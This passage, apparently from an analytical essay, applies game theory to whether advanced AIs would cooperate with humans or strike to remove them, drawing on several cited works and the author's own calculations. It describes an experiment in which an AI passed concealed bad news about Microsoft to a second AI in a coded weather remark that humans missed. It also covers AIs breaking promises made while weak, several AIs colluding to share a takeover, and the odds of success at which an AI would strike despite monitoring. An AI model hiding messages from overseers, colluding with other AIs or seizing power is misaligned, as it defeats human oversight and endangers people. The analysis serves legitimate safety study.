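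Humans could also become weaker partners without anyone attacking them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes radiologists who train with an AI's annotations on every scan. Junior doctors see what the AI has taught them to see, senior doctors lose skills they no longer practise, and both catch fewer of the errors that the AI misses. A hospital that relied on these doctors could hardly threaten to stop using the AI, because stopping would hurt the hospital more than the AI's owner. As people come to depend on AI, their threat to withdraw becomes less credible, even if the amount the AI could earn without them hasn't changed.

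### Seeing a defection in time

The slower humans are to notice a defection, the more they have to rely on a long future to deter it. Trivedi and colleagues point out that a company can change an AI system's behaviour in days, while laws, skills and customs take months or years to adapt. It can also be hard to tell whom to punish, because many dealings with AI systems are anonymous or go through intermediaries, and an owner can retrain a system or deploy it through a shell company.

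AI systems may be able to share plans with each other while hiding them from us. The Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter of an online book about voluntary cooperation, describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues. They gave an AI bad news about Microsoft and told it not to disclose the news, but said it could talk about the weather. When they asked it for investment advice about Microsoft, it replied with a remark about clouds on the horizon. Human readers didn't understand the remark, but a second AI inferred the bad news from it and adjusted its investment decision.

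Monitoring still helps a great deal if a strike takes time to prepare. Suppose a strike has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding after ten rounds of preparation, E is 5, and humans shut the AI down if they catch it preparing. Even an AI that values the future almost as much as the present does better by cooperating if humans have more than about a 4 per cent chance of catching it in each round (own working). But this assumes that humans can recognise preparation and can still shut the AI down.

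### Promises made while the AI is weak

Humans might try to make a deal with an AI that will one day be too strong to punish. While they could still switch it off, they would agree to let it grow, and it would promise to devote a good part of its resources to a future that people want. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humans shouldn't make this deal because the AI wouldn't keep its promise.

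People sometimes keep promises when it no longer benefits them, which the supplement attributes to evolution. A good reputation brings benefits only in the distant future, and natural selection could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than a disposition to be honest only when reputation matters. Training an AI is a different process and probably wouldn't produce the same general dislike. Human honour is also unreliable when one side is much more powerful than the other. European settlers in America broke treaties with tribes that could no longer resist, although the supplement notes that some treaties lasted and that some rulers have rewarded their foreign supporters generously.

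A footnote applies this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Even when nobody has fixed the number of rounds, it is sometimes obvious that a round is the last, because one side has become strong enough to betray the other without fear of retaliation, as the settlers had.

The supplement also considers an AI that badly wants a deal. In its example, a laboratory and its AI both know that a reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy them all. The AI might be able to bind itself, but the laboratory couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. It also couldn't verify any tools the AI offered for checking its mind.

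Releasing an AI in the hope that it will repay people is like buying a used car. If a working car is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one nothing, paying $8,000 makes sense only if the car is at least 80 per cent likely to work (own calculation). But a dealer who can tell that you know nothing about cars will offer you a broken one, and being desperate for a car makes this worse. An AI has no reason to repay people if it knows they would have released it whatever it intended, just as PrudentBot has no reason to cooperate with a program that always cooperates.

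In one thought experiment, an AI that wants paperclips sees that humans won't believe a promise it could later break, so it rewrites itself to value their wishes as much as paperclips. It loses some paperclips by doing this, but far fewer than it would lose if it were switched off. After the change, it doesn't want to break its promise. Humans would still have to verify that it had made the change, so the supplement's objection applies here too.

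The supplement accepts that weaker AIs may keep their word, especially if their developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. It expects this training to fail when the AI becomes superintelligent, and compares the later AI to an adult who doesn't feel bound by a promise made at age four. One commenter on LessWrong was more hopeful about training. He had argued that an AI would defect because nobody could enforce a contract against it, but he changed his mind. He now thought that developers can reward and penalise an AI's behaviour and alter its mind directly, which nobody can do to a human partner. If he is right, the AI would cooperate because of the values its developers gave it, and the argument from self-interest would be unnecessary.

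A modest request is safer than a demand for half the universe because the AI would give up little by honouring it. Sparing humans would also take little, so it could be a worthwhile precaution against a stronger civilisation. But a superintelligence facing only humans might be confident enough of going unpunished to break even a small promise.

### Bargaining with a side that is getting stronger

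In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein asks whether the destructiveness of war would keep the peace between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. War destroys part of what the two sides are dividing (a fifth of it, in his example with Salib), so some division is always better for both than fighting. But to avoid war, they must agree on who would probably win and trust each other to keep the deal.

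Goldstein doubts that either condition would hold. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war, and there have been no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. The two sides may also interpret the same evidence differently, and each would have reasons to bluff. If both think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, each demands at least 56 per cent of the pot, so their demands add up to at least 112 per cent (own working). In the removal model, the AI acts on its own estimate of s, so an AI that overestimates s may strike when it is likely to fail.

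Trust is harder still when one side's power is growing. AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they might learn to improve themselves. Suppose there are two rounds, each with a pot worth 1. The winner of a war in the first round takes both pots, minus the fifth that war destroys. Humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war in the first round but only a 10 per cent chance in the second.

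Fighting now is worth 1.44 to humans. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them all of the first pot, but in the second round it will concede no more than the 0.08 they could get by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to them, so they attack. War leaves the AI with an expected 0.16, so it would have promised much more to avoid war, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. If humans' chance of winning fell only to 60 per cent, the AI's best credible offer would be worth 1.48 and peace would be possible (own working).

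Goldstein cites similar work by the political scientist James Fearon. Bargaining may still prevent war when power shifts gradually, but sudden shifts are more dangerous. A deal can also shift power itself. Humans and an AI can't easily compromise over whether it may improve itself, because even limited improvement gives it more power to demand the rest. Accepting an off switch shifts power the other way and weakens the AI in every later negotiation.

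His proposed remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow and giving AIs a part in democratic institutions. Trade may also help, because a rising power that benefits from the present arrangement has less reason to overturn it. In the removal model, better measurement makes a mistaken strike less likely, a limit on growth can keep s low, and a share in the existing order raises what the AI gains by cooperating.

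Limits on war are harder to assess. Human enemies sometimes restrain themselves at lines that both sides can recognise, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein worries that AIs, which may have no cities or civilians, would share few such lines with us. Restraint would save lives if war came, but it also makes a failed attack less damaging to the attacker. By my own calculation, with E at 5, an AI that still earned 2 a round after failing, instead of nothing, would strike with any chance of success above one third.

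### If success is uncertain

Optimists can also draw a good reply from the removal model. An AI that expects 3 a round from cooperation has a lot to lose, so a strike has to be likely to succeed. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers the claim that almost any advanced AI will want to survive and gather resources. He argues that these drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it, because a lower chance of success also weakens its motive to fight. With E at 5, reducing the chance of success, s, from 0.9 to 0.7 cuts the average gain from striking from 1.5 a round to 0.5, and reducing it below 0.6 removes the gain (own working).

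This reply is strongest when the AI gains a lot from cooperating. An AI that expects to be deleted tomorrow gives up almost nothing by attacking, so even a small chance of success may be reason enough to attack. The reply also applies only while humans can still resist, and an AI that is willing to wait can use that time to become more powerful.

### Many AIs that check each other

An AI that could defeat humanity might still have to fear other AIs. The Foresight Institute's chapter proposes relying on this instead of trying to build a single AI with perfect values. Civilisation already coordinates people and institutions with conflicting goals through voluntary exchange, and the chapter suggests extending this to AIs. An AI that is one small player among many gains from upholding the rules, because they let it make use of everyone else's work. The chapter's model is the US Constitution,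 which sets institutions against one another so that none needs to be trustworthy.

In the removal model, other AIs lower the chance that a strike succeeds. If a strike would otherwise succeed nine times in ten and E is 5, a more than one-in-three chance that other AIs will defeat it is enough to deter it (own working). Hendrycks considers institutions in which cooperators band together against exploiters one of the more promising ways to make AIs cooperate, along with incentives and consciences.

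But the other AIs need a reason to defend humans. They could instead join the attack and share the proceeds. Suppose removing humans would free resources worth 2 a round. One AI acting alone would go from 3 to 5, while four AIs sharing equally would each go from 3 to 3.5 and would need to be 86 per cent sure of success (own working). Sharing makes the attack less tempting, but four AIs are also more likely to win than one. Mutual checks protect a group when at least some of the powerful want to protect it. The Constitution that the chapter admires did not stop the United States from driving Native Americans off land that its own treaties had guaranteed them.

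The chapter notes that its framework can fail if one entity becomes nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. Even expecting this is dangerous, because a government that believes a rival's AI is about to take over has a reason to attack first, whether or not the belief is true.

It also suggests that comparative advantage may keep humans useful to AIs that surpass us at everything. As with Alice and Betty, this wouldn't protect us from an AI that could gain more by taking what we have than by trading with us, unless the AI was unsure of winning.

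A reader of the chapter objected that voluntary exchange has been wonderful for humans but not for orangutans, which have no place in our economy even though they are good at things we aren't. The chapter attributes the mistreatment of animals to the lack of voluntary arrangements between species, and points out that we have a chance to set up such arrangements with AIs before they become powerful. The same reader also warned that a clever AI could leave humans with very little even if everyone kept to the rules. People make predictable mistakes about what is good for them, so the AI could persuade them to agree to one bad bargain after another.

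Trivedi and colleagues are also wary of leaving cooperation to competition among AIs. They argue that competition rewards cooperators when the same identifiable partners keep meeting, when players can build reputations and punish cheats, and when all this happens before too much damage is done. They think AI systems often fail to meet these conditions. Pricing programs, for example, have learned to keep prices high without being told to collude.

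Trivedi and colleagues are themselves concerned with AIs that developers train as if the rest of the world will stay the same. For example, competing AI systems make false restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get dinner although the tables are empty. Each system does its job, but together they reach a bad equilibrium. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society steers towards better equilibria, and they conclude that an AI trained in this way is unlikely to take part in that process, however capable it is. They recommend testing AIs against people and programs that adapt to them.

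They also argue that such an AI undermines itself, because the harder it exploits people's habits, the faster people change them. This gives it a practical reason for restraint, much as retaliation does in the repeated game. But that reason depends on people being free to change what they do, so it would not apply to an AI that could remove or fully control them.
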